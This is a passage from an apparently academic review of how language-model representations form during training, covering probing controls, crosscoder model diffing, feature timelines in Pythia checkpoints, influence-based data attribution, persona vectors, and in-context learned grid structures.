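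To test this, they changed the meanings of the commands while leaving the model and its activations alone. In the "flip" version, left and right change places. In the "adversarial" version, "turn right" means move forward, "move" means turn left, and the other commands change as well. Suppose that the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move":

| Meanings | After "turn right" | After "move" |
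|---|---|---|
| Original | faces east | one square east, facing east |
| Flip | faces west | one square west, facing west |
| Adversarial | one square north, facing north | one square north, facing west |

They trained new probes to predict the robot's path under each set of meanings. If the activations contain only the commands, a probe should be able to learn any of these meanings about equally well. If they already contain the robot's original path, the original meanings should be easier. The results for the robot's current state were:

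| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings did better in every comparison. Control tasks with random labels could not have tested the same hypothesis, because random labels would not preserve how commands combine.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. The adversarial meanings produce the largest differences, but they may also be harder to follow, because four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original language. The flip version is a fairer comparison because the robot's path is just as complicated, but there the advantage of the original meanings is only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points. Jin and Rinard expected a smaller gap here, since a probe can get the flipped path by reflecting the original. The model's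 prompt also contains the resulting grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so a probe could use them to predict the original path but not the flipped one. Testing the probes only on programs that fail to produce the required grid would help separate these explanations.

The training record illustrates why such a control is necessary. Jin and Rinard saved the activations after about every 5% of training and distinguished three phases. In the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10% were correct. At one point, it answered every example with nine commands to pick up a marker. From then until the three-quarter mark, its programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct. In the last quarter, this figure rose to more than 90%.

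The high semantic content measured in the first phase came from the probes themselves, which can easily learn what a handful of repetitive programs do. It disappeared when the researchers subtracted the result for the flipped meanings. Semantic content was lowest in the middle phase and then rose along with the share of correct programs. In the second half of training, the two were strongly correlated (R² between 0.82 and 0.90).

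Jin and Rinard also report that the activations predict the robot's state after commands the model has not yet written. For two commands ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, while assuming that the state would not change was right 75.6% of the time. For one command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe. Jin and Rinard did not edit the activations to see whether the programs changed, so by Harding's criteria, the experiment provides evidence that the activations carry information about future states, but not that the model uses it.

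### What carries over to large models

These experiments disprove the general claim that a network trained to predict the next token can only pick up surface patterns. Othello-GPT learned to track a hidden board position and to use it. A language model could therefore learn to do something similar, but the experiments don't show how common this is. Almost every prediction in Othello depends on the board, so training strongly favors states that track it, whereas many predictions about ordinary text don't depend on the facts the text describes.

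Grokking may carry over even less directly. It appeared when a network trained on a small set of examples thousands of times, and the delay vanished when there was enough data. Language models usually see most of their training text only a few times. The more general lesson, that a mechanism can develop long before it shows in behaviour, doesn't depend on those conditions. But finding the mechanism in time may be hard. Nanda, Chan and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and their measures apply only to that task.

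The methods are easier to transfer. Researchers can compare a trained model with an untrained one, train a probe on an alternative set of meanings, and try other ways of dividing up a subject when a representation seems complicated. But even in Othello, where there were few plausible alternatives to "black or white", a group of experts started with the wrong division.

Large models also mix mechanisms much more than these networks do. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the same model contains sophisticated mechanisms, memorised text and rules of thumb. A language model could have a circuit for adding on a clock and still complete "10 o'clock plus 5 hours is" from memory, because the answer is common in its training text. To find out which mechanism produced that answer, researchers would have to intervene on the circuit while the model answers that question.

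## Records of features forming during real training runs

Nanda, Chan and colleagues could look for the addition circuit in earlier checkpoints because they already knew its five frequencies. Nobody has such a description of a language model, so researchers who want to know when its features formed have to find the features first and then recognise the same ones in other checkpoints.

### The same feature at different times

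Every checkpoint has its own activation space. A direction that responds to Paris at step 100,000 may respond to nothing in particular at step 1,000, because training can rotate the activations as long as the later layers change with them. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 512 in one autoencoder is unrelated to feature 512 in another. They can try to match similar features afterwards, but the features vary a good deal even between autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint.

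Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that learns one dictionary for several layers or networks at once. Let aₜ(x) be the activation for text x at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from all the checkpoints together,

f(x) = ReLU(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that list, using a separate decoder for each:

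âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + bₜ.

Training minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dₜᵢ‖,

where dₜᵢ, a column of Dₜ, is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*.

A feature can therefore have different directions at different checkpoints, but it has only one strength for each text. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, Yun and colleagues had counted features as the same if they had the same direction, whereas in a crosscoder, they are the same if they are active on the same data. If a direction responds to the word "Paris" early in training and to the city later, a crosscoder would show one feature fading and another growing, because it can't show a single feature changing its content.

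### Dating a feature by its decoder norm

The second term of the loss penalizes long decoder vectors at every checkpoint. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the activations at step 500, the loss is lowest when its vector at that checkpoint is zero. Researchers can therefore see when a feature appears by plotting the length of its decoder vector (the decoder norm) against the training step.

The penalty also distorts the dates. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active, and its real contribution to the activation at some checkpoint has length *c*. The crosscoder then chooses the norm *d* that minimises (c − d)² + λd, which is c − λ/2, or zero if *c* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, an imaginary feature would look like this:

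| Training step | Real contribution | Decoder norm |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The decoder norms put the feature's first appearance at step 1,000, although it was weakly present at 512.

### Shared features that looked new

Researchers found this kind of distortion while studying chat tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by decoder norm. Most were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Tuning seemed to have created the features found only in the chat model.

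The researchers presented this as preliminary, and they could not easily interpret most of the features specific to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise found that such features tended to be more polysemantic and active on more inputs than features shared between models.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of the problem to the penalty. One fault, which they call complete shrinkage, is shown in the table above, where a feature that is weaker in the base model can end up with a norm of zero there. The other, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature of strength 1, with a decoder norm of 1 in each model, has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two features of strength 1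 that are active on the same texts, one with a norm of 1 only in the base model and the other with a norm of 1 only in the tuned model, also have a total penalty of 2. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns two separate ones instead, a feature that tuning did not change looks like one that disappeared and one that is new.

To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new feature would best fit the base model's activations and how much would best fit the chat model's. The ratio of the base amount to the chat amount should be near 0 if the feature is really new and near 1 if both models have it equally. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A feature hidden by shrinkage should show up in the missed part, and a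 decoupled feature should show up in the rebuilt part.

In the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them failed these tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that, instead of penalizing norms, kept only the strongest features across each batch of texts, an average of 100 per input. It found more features that were actually new to the chat model, even though fewer appeared to be. Among them were features for false information, personal questions put to the model, and several reasons to refuse a request. The researchers also found that these features helped to account for the difference between the two models' predictions.

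Tuning may also change how a model uses a feature it already has. For a few thousand of the features shared by Claude 3 Sonnet before and after tuning, the directions in the two versions were weakly or negatively correlated. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate. If they are right, each feature would have the same content before and after tuning according to theories based on what a state responds to, but might not according to theories based on how the state is used.

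In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder for the model before tuning and fine-tune its dictionary instead of using a joint one. Researchers can then see how each dictionary entry changes.

### When concepts appear in Pythia

Most records of features during pretraining come from Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each, from step 0 to step 143,000. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of these checkpoints for the versions with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the usual penalty with one that levels off for strong features, which should reduce shrinkage. They also used linear probes to check that decoder norms reflect a feature's strength.

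The features followed two main patterns. Some were already present in the random initial weights, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, by almost 90 degrees, and turned slowly after that.

The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with two simple statistics, how common each token is and how often it follows the token before it. The predictions came to match both early in training, and for a time the loss was close to the lowest value a model could reach using only these statistics. They therefore propose that the model first learns coarse statistics and then reduces the loss further by forming sparse features in superposition.

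As a measure of how the features share space, they used

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, while two equal features with the same direction score ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, which suggests that the old features were making room for new ones. In the smaller model, it eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions.

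More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4's complexity ratings for 100 features had a correlation of 0.309 with the time at which each feature was strongest. The order was clearer for types of feature that the researchers could identify by a rule. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because the attention heads responsible for induction depend on other heads that attend to the previous token.

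The solvable linear networks predict that strong patterns are learned first. These results don't test that directly, because a complex pattern isn't necessarily weak. Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually.

Ge and colleagues also asked which features helped the model choose "are" in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of features spoiled its performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. Features for plural nouns came first in training, followed by features for phrases like "near the desk". Three of these phrase features each had the largest effect at different points, so the features responsible for the model's performance can change while that performance stays steady.

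### From word endings to plural nouns

A feature can be strong without doing anything for a particular task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore dated features by their effects. They used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and defined

m(x) = log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb).

A feature's indirect effect is how much *m* increases when researchers set the feature to zero. Suppose that after "The octopi", a model gives "have" a probability of 0.3 and "has" a probability of 0.1, so *m* is −1.10. If both probabilities become 0.2 without the feature, *m* rises to 0, and the feature's indirect effect is 1.10. When researchers compare three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect at each one is its absolute effect divided by the sum of all three absolute effects. Effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 give relative effects of 0.1, 0.3 and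 0.6.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this measure to three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. In Pythia, accuracy on the verbs went from about 50%, which is chance, to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens and described the most important features without seeing their scores:

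| What the feature responds to | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The string "man", including in "manned aircraft" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features tend to respond to particular strings and the later ones to grammatical classes. New features kept gaining importance after 4 billion tokens, even though the model's accuracy had levelled off.

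BLOOM developed in a similar way. After 6 billion tokens of training, it had a separate feature for the main verb in English, and most of the features it used across languages responded to punctuation. By 341 billion, the features that mattered for French, English, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more, though the overlap had dipped slightly in between. Hindi and Arabic still shared less with the other languages, and many of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation.

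The scores are estimates from gradients, so the researchers checked them by removing the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time. In Pythia, the relative effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the effects of removing the features, compared with 0.787 for decoder norms. This supports the claims about when a feature mattered, but not the descriptions of what it responds to. Bayazit and colleagues warn that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret, which may exaggerate the contrast between early and late features.

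Their crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. A feature's effect at a checkpoint is measured through its decoder vector there, so if shrinkage has reduced that vector to zero, the measured effect will also be zero. Decoupling could explain the odd record of the "man" feature, because a second feature might have served the same function at 4 billion tokens. Ignoring the signs of effects may also hide changes, because a feature that first hurts the model's accuracy and later helps it by the same amount looks equally important at both times.

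### Fifty lasting features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints. They then paired features across checkpoints if their strengths had a correlation of at least 0.5 over 20,000 token positions. Unlike a crosscoder, this method allows a feature's response to shift gradually. They call a feature a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 of these, and 37 were present by step 1,000. The larger model had 49, and 29 were present by then.

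Features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints may explain some of this difference, because the first interval is 1,000 steps long and two of the later ones are 40,000. If imperfect matching produced the same number of apparent births in every interval, the rate per step would be 40 times higher in the first interval than in those two, even with no change in the model.

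To test whether the carriers matter, the researchers replaced every carrier with its average value in all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with the result for two other groups of features of about the same size. Features in the first group were active on a similarly wide range of texts but had not lasted as long. Features in the second were at the bottom of the hierarchy, meaning that no other feature's range of texts fell within theirs.

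| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M | Rise in loss, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly broad, shorter-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In the smaller model, the intervals for lasting and shorter-lived features overlap a good deal. The larger model provides much better evidence that lasting features matter more, although its shorter-lived broad features mattered less than those at the bottom, which we would not expect from the smaller model's results. The features whose removal did the most damage dealt with things like the boundaries between bytes rather than recognisable subjects.

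The study summarises another result as "function precedes direction", where "function" means the pattern of inputs on which a feature is active, not what teleosemantics means by the word. At step 1,000, the carriers' patterns already resembled their final ones, but their directions were hardly closer to their final directions than expected by chance. A simple classifier using only the patterns at step 1,000 could also predict which features would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other feature, it ranked the carrier higher about four times out of five.

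For theories like Neander's, which base a state's content on what it responds to, this suggests that some features had roughly their final content very early. Whether they acquired their use later is unclear. Giving the finished model the carriers' early directions raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model, about as much as removing them, but this shows only that the finished model's later layers don't use the early directions, which the later layers at step 1,000 may have used.

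These results apply only to common features. The researchers counted a feature only if it was active on at least 0.5% of token positions, so a Paris feature would have to be active on at least one token in 200 to qualify.

### The readout and the warm-up

A model's outputs can be a poor guide to what its internal states carry. A matrix called the readout, with a row of weights for every token, turns the final activation into scores. If *h* is the activation and *w* the row for a token, the token's score is *h* · *w*, and between two checkpoints it changes by

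Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

A model may therefore start to answer correctly because its activations improve, its readout improves, or both. Let the activation *h* be (2, 1) after "The keys to the cabinet". If the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is" equals (−0.5, 0.5), "are" scores 0.5 lower than "is". If training changes the difference between the rows to (0, 1), "are" scores 1 higher than "is", although *h* is the same.

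He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found such a delay in Pythia. By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Replacing its readout with one from any other intermediate checkpoint didn't help. By Harding's criteria, the activations carried the information before there was any sign that the model used it to choose a verb. This also makes the dates in *Crosscoding Through Time* harder to interpret, because a feature's effect on the choice of verb depends on each checkpoint's readout.

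He and colleagues tracked the readout with a crosscoder trained on its weights instead of on activations. In three Pythia models, six measures of change, taken together, peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600. The rows also came to reflect word meanings. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, probes could distinguish all 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as words for animals.

This period includes step 1,430, where Pythia's learning-rate warm-up ends. Developers usually raise the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, gradually at the start to keep training stable. Weights move faster when the rate is higher, so measures of change between checkpoints could peak near the end of the warm-up whatever the model is learning. The same problem affects the other Pythia studies, since they report changes at about the same time. At 2 million tokens per step, their dates compare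 as follows:

| Event in Pythia | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Verb accuracy rises from chance to above 90% (Bayazit and colleagues) | about 64 to 2,000 |
| Phase of fastest turnover (Stecher and colleagues) | 0 to 1,000 |
| Features form and change direction (Ge and colleagues) | around 1,000 |
| Readout reorganises (He and colleagues) | about 512 to 1,600 |
| Warm-up ends | 1,430 |

These studies all examined models trained with the same schedule, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia also has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the available checkpoints are too far apart to check whether the changes closely follow the end of the warm-up.

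He and colleagues tried to separate the causes by training four small models of 31 million parameters each. When they multiplied only the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 and 4, the median step at which its features were strongest was 128, 64 and 32, respectively. A faster readout also narrowed the early gap between what probes could find and what the model predicted, while the final losses differed by no more than 0.06. Halving the warm-up from 1,430 to 715 steps did not change the median.

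The last result is weak evidence against an effect of warm-up. If the learning rate rises linearly over W steps, the sum of the rates up to step *t* is proportional to t²/W. Reaching a given sum then takes half as many steps when the rate is four times higher, as happened with the readout. Halving the warm-up should divide the number of steps by √2, moving the median from 64 to about 45. The nearest saved checkpoints were at steps 32 and 64, so the experiment could easily have missed such a shift. It also used one run per condition, and these medians fall long before the warm-up ends.

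Other models would better test whether the 1% figure is general. In OLMo-2-7B, He and colleagues found the most change between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the way through its first stage of training, but this peak could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In the smaller OLMo model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, verb accuracy first rose substantially at 2 billion tokens. That is close to Pythia's token count but less than 0.1% of OLMo's training, so it would be unwise to treat 1% as a general law.

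### Dating changes without naming features

Some methods find changes in a network without identifying any features. One measures the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, the theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same result. The coefficient measures how quickly the region of weights with nearly the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss decreases. Suppose there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free to vary, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. The coefficient is the power of ε to which the area is proportional, so it is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower value means that the loss constrains the weights less, and in this sense the model is simpler.

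*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the measure to single attention heads and to chosen kinds of data. The heads have similar curves early in training, but the curves later separate, and different types of head follow different patterns. Comparing a head's curves on different kinds of data also suggests what it specialises in. According to the study, the method depends on tracking the values throughout training, since the final values are much less informative.

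Bayazit and colleagues mention another approach, POLCA, in which Kangaslahti and colleagues look for sudden improvements in the loss on groups of similar examples, which a smooth overall loss curve can hide. Neither method requires a dictionary of features, so shrinkage and decoupling can't affect the dates they give. But a head's complexity could change when the model learns almost any content, so researchers need other evidence to identify what it learned.

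### From a date to an explanation

Suppose a crosscoder shows a feature for the word "Paris" growing from step 2,000 and a second feature growing from step 20,000. The second feature is also active on texts that mention only the Eiffel Tower. It may have grown because it helped the model predict "Seine" and "Louvre" in texts about the city, or because it helped predict "France" in certain sentences. On an account like Shea's, the reason it grew could affect what it represents, but the decoder norms could be the same in both cases.

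For theories that ignore history, a training record can only show when the relevant correlations or uses began. Theories that appeal to selection or learning need more than a date, because they depend on which effects led training to keep the feature. Relative indirect effects are the closest evidence of this, since they measure whether a feature was useful at the time. But a feature that helps choose verbs may have survived for another reason. If the "man" feature really did almost nothing for verb agreement at 4 billion tokens, something else probably kept it in the network until it affected verb agreement again.

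Records can still rule out explanations. For example, a feature can't have arisen by drawing on another that formed later. About a third of the persistent carriers were weakly active at step 0, before training had changed any weights. On a purely correlational theory of content, these features already carried information, and so perhaps had some content, before they had any use. If content requires selection, they had none until training began to reinforce them. Their development resembles natural selection more than gradient descent usually does, because there were variants to select from at the start.

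Simon and colleagues compare simple regularities found in deep learning to physical laws such as Kepler's, which described how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. The tendency of features for particular strings to form before features for grammatical classes is a much looser regularity, and so far it is only a description. Changing the learning rate showed that the speed of the readout affects when its features develop. To find out why a feature responds to Paris rather than something else, researchers have to change the training texts.

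## Experiments that trace or change the data behind a representation

The claim that guidebooks gave a model its Paris direction implies that if the same network had trained without them, the direction would not have formed or would have had different content. For example, it might have responded only to Parisian politics, or to the word "Paris" in any sense. Checkpoints can't settle whether the claim is true, because they record only the run that took place.

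The direct test is to retrain the model without the guidebooks. Everything else must stay the same, including the random starting weights and the order of the texts. Researchers also need a run that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen texts, because any change to the data alters the network a little.

Even then, an unchanged direction wouldn't show that the guidebooks played no part. If two stones break a window at the same moment, both contribute, even if the window would still have broken with one of them missing. Training texts can overlap in the same way, which is why Karkada and colleagues still found the months on a circle after removing every co-occurrence of one month with another. Researchers may have to remove a large group of texts before anything changes, and retraining a large model for every group is too expensive.

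### Estimating the effect of one text

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from a single trained model. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The method calculates how some measurement *f* on the trained model would change if one training text *z* counted slightly more in the loss:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f.

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and ∇f is the gradient of the measurement. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would move, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in *f*.

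Suppose a model with one weight, *w*, learns to guess a number from the examples 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each example is half the squared error, *w* settles at the average, 3. If *f* is *w* itself, the influence of the 6 is +3, because the slope of its loss is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1. Each example counts for a third of the average loss, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower *w* by 1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula extrapolates linearly, which is inaccurate here because the 6 is a third of the data. Removing one example from a million would be a much smaller step.

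The formula is harder to apply to language models because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, or about 200 trillion entries for a model with only 14 million weights. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does not calculate influence, which is intractable at its scale, but retrieves the training passages that most resemble an output. It describes this as a proxy for influence and not a causal account. Resemblance and influence can differ a good deal. For example, a passage about the Louvre may closely resemble the model's answer but have had almost no influence on it, because the model already predicted the passage well, so its gradient was small.

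### Which texts build an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied the formula to parts of a network instead of its outputs. They let *f* measure how well an attention head does its job, and they included only that head's weights in the calculation. Their main case was the induction head, which raises the probability of B after a text of the form A B … A. In four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they scored every training text from the period when these heads form. The highest-scoring texts were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

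They then checked the scores by retraining. In one run they ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, and in another they used those texts twice. The heads developed more slowly in the first run and faster in the second, while adding or removing random texts made little difference. Texts chosen for one induction head also affected the others. So high-scoring texts do affect how the heads develop, at least in small models. The researchers also calculated scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them because of the cost.

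The high-scoring texts changed how fast the heads formed, but the heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without them. Chen and colleagues' claim that these texts are necessary for the heads to develop therefore seems too strong. Induction scores also kept rising when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts in part of this period. The heads seem to depend on the training text as a whole, as the researchers also say. Testing whether they need repetitive text at all would require a training run with almost no repetition.

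The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the texts that scored highest for the smallest Pythia model, then write programs to generate artificial texts with those patterns. Adding these texts to the training data raised induction scores in all four models by about 10% to 16%. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 when the patterns came from that model's own high-scoring texts. Repetition is probably responsible for the increase, since the programs reproduce the structure of the texts but not their subject matter.

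This is good evidence about a mechanism, but an induction head copies whatever came before, so we learn little from it about how a state comes to stand for one thing rather than another. For sparse autoencoder features, Chen and colleagues offer only preliminary examples. Their method also counts only a text's direct effect on a head's own weights, although a text may help an induction head by improving the earlier heads it depends on.

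### Influence on features and trait directions

Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, calculate how much training texts influence a direction with a known label, such as one from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. They use directions because influence scores for a single output can favour training texts with similar wording over texts with similar meaning. They also found that simple approximations based on probes worked about as well as the full calculation and were more than ten times faster.

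Training can change what activates a feature, or what the model does when the feature is active. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) separates these effects for features related to refusal. One feature responded to several things, including requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. By the study's estimates, every training example strengthened the association between this feature and refusal, but examples of refusing harmful requests strengthened it more than examples of complying with harmless ones. Both kinds of example affected the feature's activity about equally, so the difference came from the outputs, which moved further towards refusal on harmful prompts. The association is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the feature caused any refusals.

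In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used directions to predict the effect of fine-tuning before it happened. To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, they took a model's average activation on responses that show the trait and subtracted its average on responses that don't. For a set of fine-tuning examples, they then calculated

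projection difference = average of [h(training response) − h(model's own response)] · **v**,

where **v** is the trait direction with length 1 and both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose the responses in two datasets both have an average projection of 3 on the sycophancy direction. If the model's own responses average 1 on the first set of prompts and 2.9 on the second, the differences are 2 and 0.1. Only the first dataset should make the model much more sycophantic, although both are equally sycophantic themselves. In the experiments, datasets with larger differences did tend to produce larger increases in the trait.

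The direction existed before fine-tuning, so the prediction is about how far the model will move along it. It doesn't explain how the direction came to represent sycophancy. Datasets that differ in sycophancy probably differ in other ways too. Rewriting individual examples would be a stricter test, because researchers could change how sycophantic an example is without changing its subject. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) takes this approach to unanswerable questions. It learns the direction for such questions from a separate set of examples, so the texts under study don't help define the direction used to measure their effect.

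### Learning which country is larger

When researchers add their own data to a training set, they know exactly what a model could learn from it. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Models of this size don't learn to answer such questions from natural text alone, so the researchers added artificial sentences that compare two countries by area and name the larger one. These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the 1.1 billion tokens.

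A model might choose a country because it has seen the name more often, because of its position in the question, or because the country really is larger. In the corpus that supplied the natural text, France has 211.5 million mentions and Brazil 67.3 million, but Brazil is about 15 times the size of France. To find out which strategy a model was following, Chan and colleagues fitted an equation to its choices at each checkpoint:

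P(first country) = σ(b + w₁ × log(ratio of mentions) + w₂ × log(ratio of areas)).

σ again turns the total into a probability, and *b* represents a preference for a position. If France comes first, the two logarithms are 1.15 and −2.74, so frequency favours France and area favours Brazil. The researchers removed one term at a time and measured how much worse the equation predicted the model's choices.

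| Share of artificial sentences | Follows frequency | Follows position | Follows area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | early and briefly | until the end | never |
| 0.01% | early and briefly | until the end | never |
| 0.1% | early and briefly | for a while | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | early and briefly | no such phase | within 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 in all four conditions. The models learned the correct comparison only above some critical density of examples, which must lie between 0.01% and 0.1%. The mixes differed only in their data, and each result comes from three runs with different random seeds, so the results are strong evidence that the data determined which strategies the models learned.

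It is less clear that the threshold depends on density, because with a fixed total, a higher density also means more examples. If a sentence takes about 20 tokens, the 0.01% mix contains some 5,500 sentences and the 0.1% mix 55,000. The 215 countries and territories make 23,005 pairs, so the smaller set couldn't cover them all. Chan and colleagues recognise that a model could memorise comparisons, and ran a separate test with 20% of the pairs held out. To separate density from number, researchers could keep the number of artificial sentences the same and vary the amount of natural text.

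In a second experiment, they selected texts that mention all countries about equally often. This greatly weakened the frequency phase, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. The phase almost vanished when the artificial sentences were balanced too. It therefore depends on natural text mentioning a few countries far more than the rest. However, balancing the mentions also changes the topics, since it replaces texts about the United States with texts about places like Madagascar.

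The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on natural text alone. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency predicted its choices best in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more frequent item is usually the wrong answer in those nine, so partial knowledge can't explain the result. Only the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models learned to compare areas, the first after about 1 trillion tokens and the second after about 400 billion. Nobody changed these models' training data, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models.

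Chan and colleagues identified the phases from the models' answers and did not look for an internal state that represents area. Their balanced data would be useful for such a search because, in natural text, a country's area and its number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A probe for area could therefore do fairly well by detecting how familiar a country is. Researchers could train one model on natural text and another on balanced text. If a direction orders countries by area in both models, it is unlikely to represent familiarity.

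### Words on a grid

A model's representations can also change without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid, in which each step moves to a neighbouring word. The prompt did not describe the grid. After about a thousand words, the model gave valid next steps a total probability of around 90%. Its average activations for the 16 words also formed a grid when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation.

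Park and colleagues measured the change by adding up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring words *i* and *j*.

This sum reached its lowest value shortly before the model's predictions improved, which suggested that the model first learns the arrangement and then uses it. Older associations could survive alongside the new ones. When the researchers scrambled the order of the days of the week, the usual circle of days remained in the two strongest directions, and the new order appeared in the next two.

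To test whether the model uses the arrangement, Park and colleagues edited the activation of the last word along the two strongest directions to give it another word's position on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without an edit. Editing three directions raised this to 68%. They treat the result as preliminary evidence that the arrangement has some causal role.

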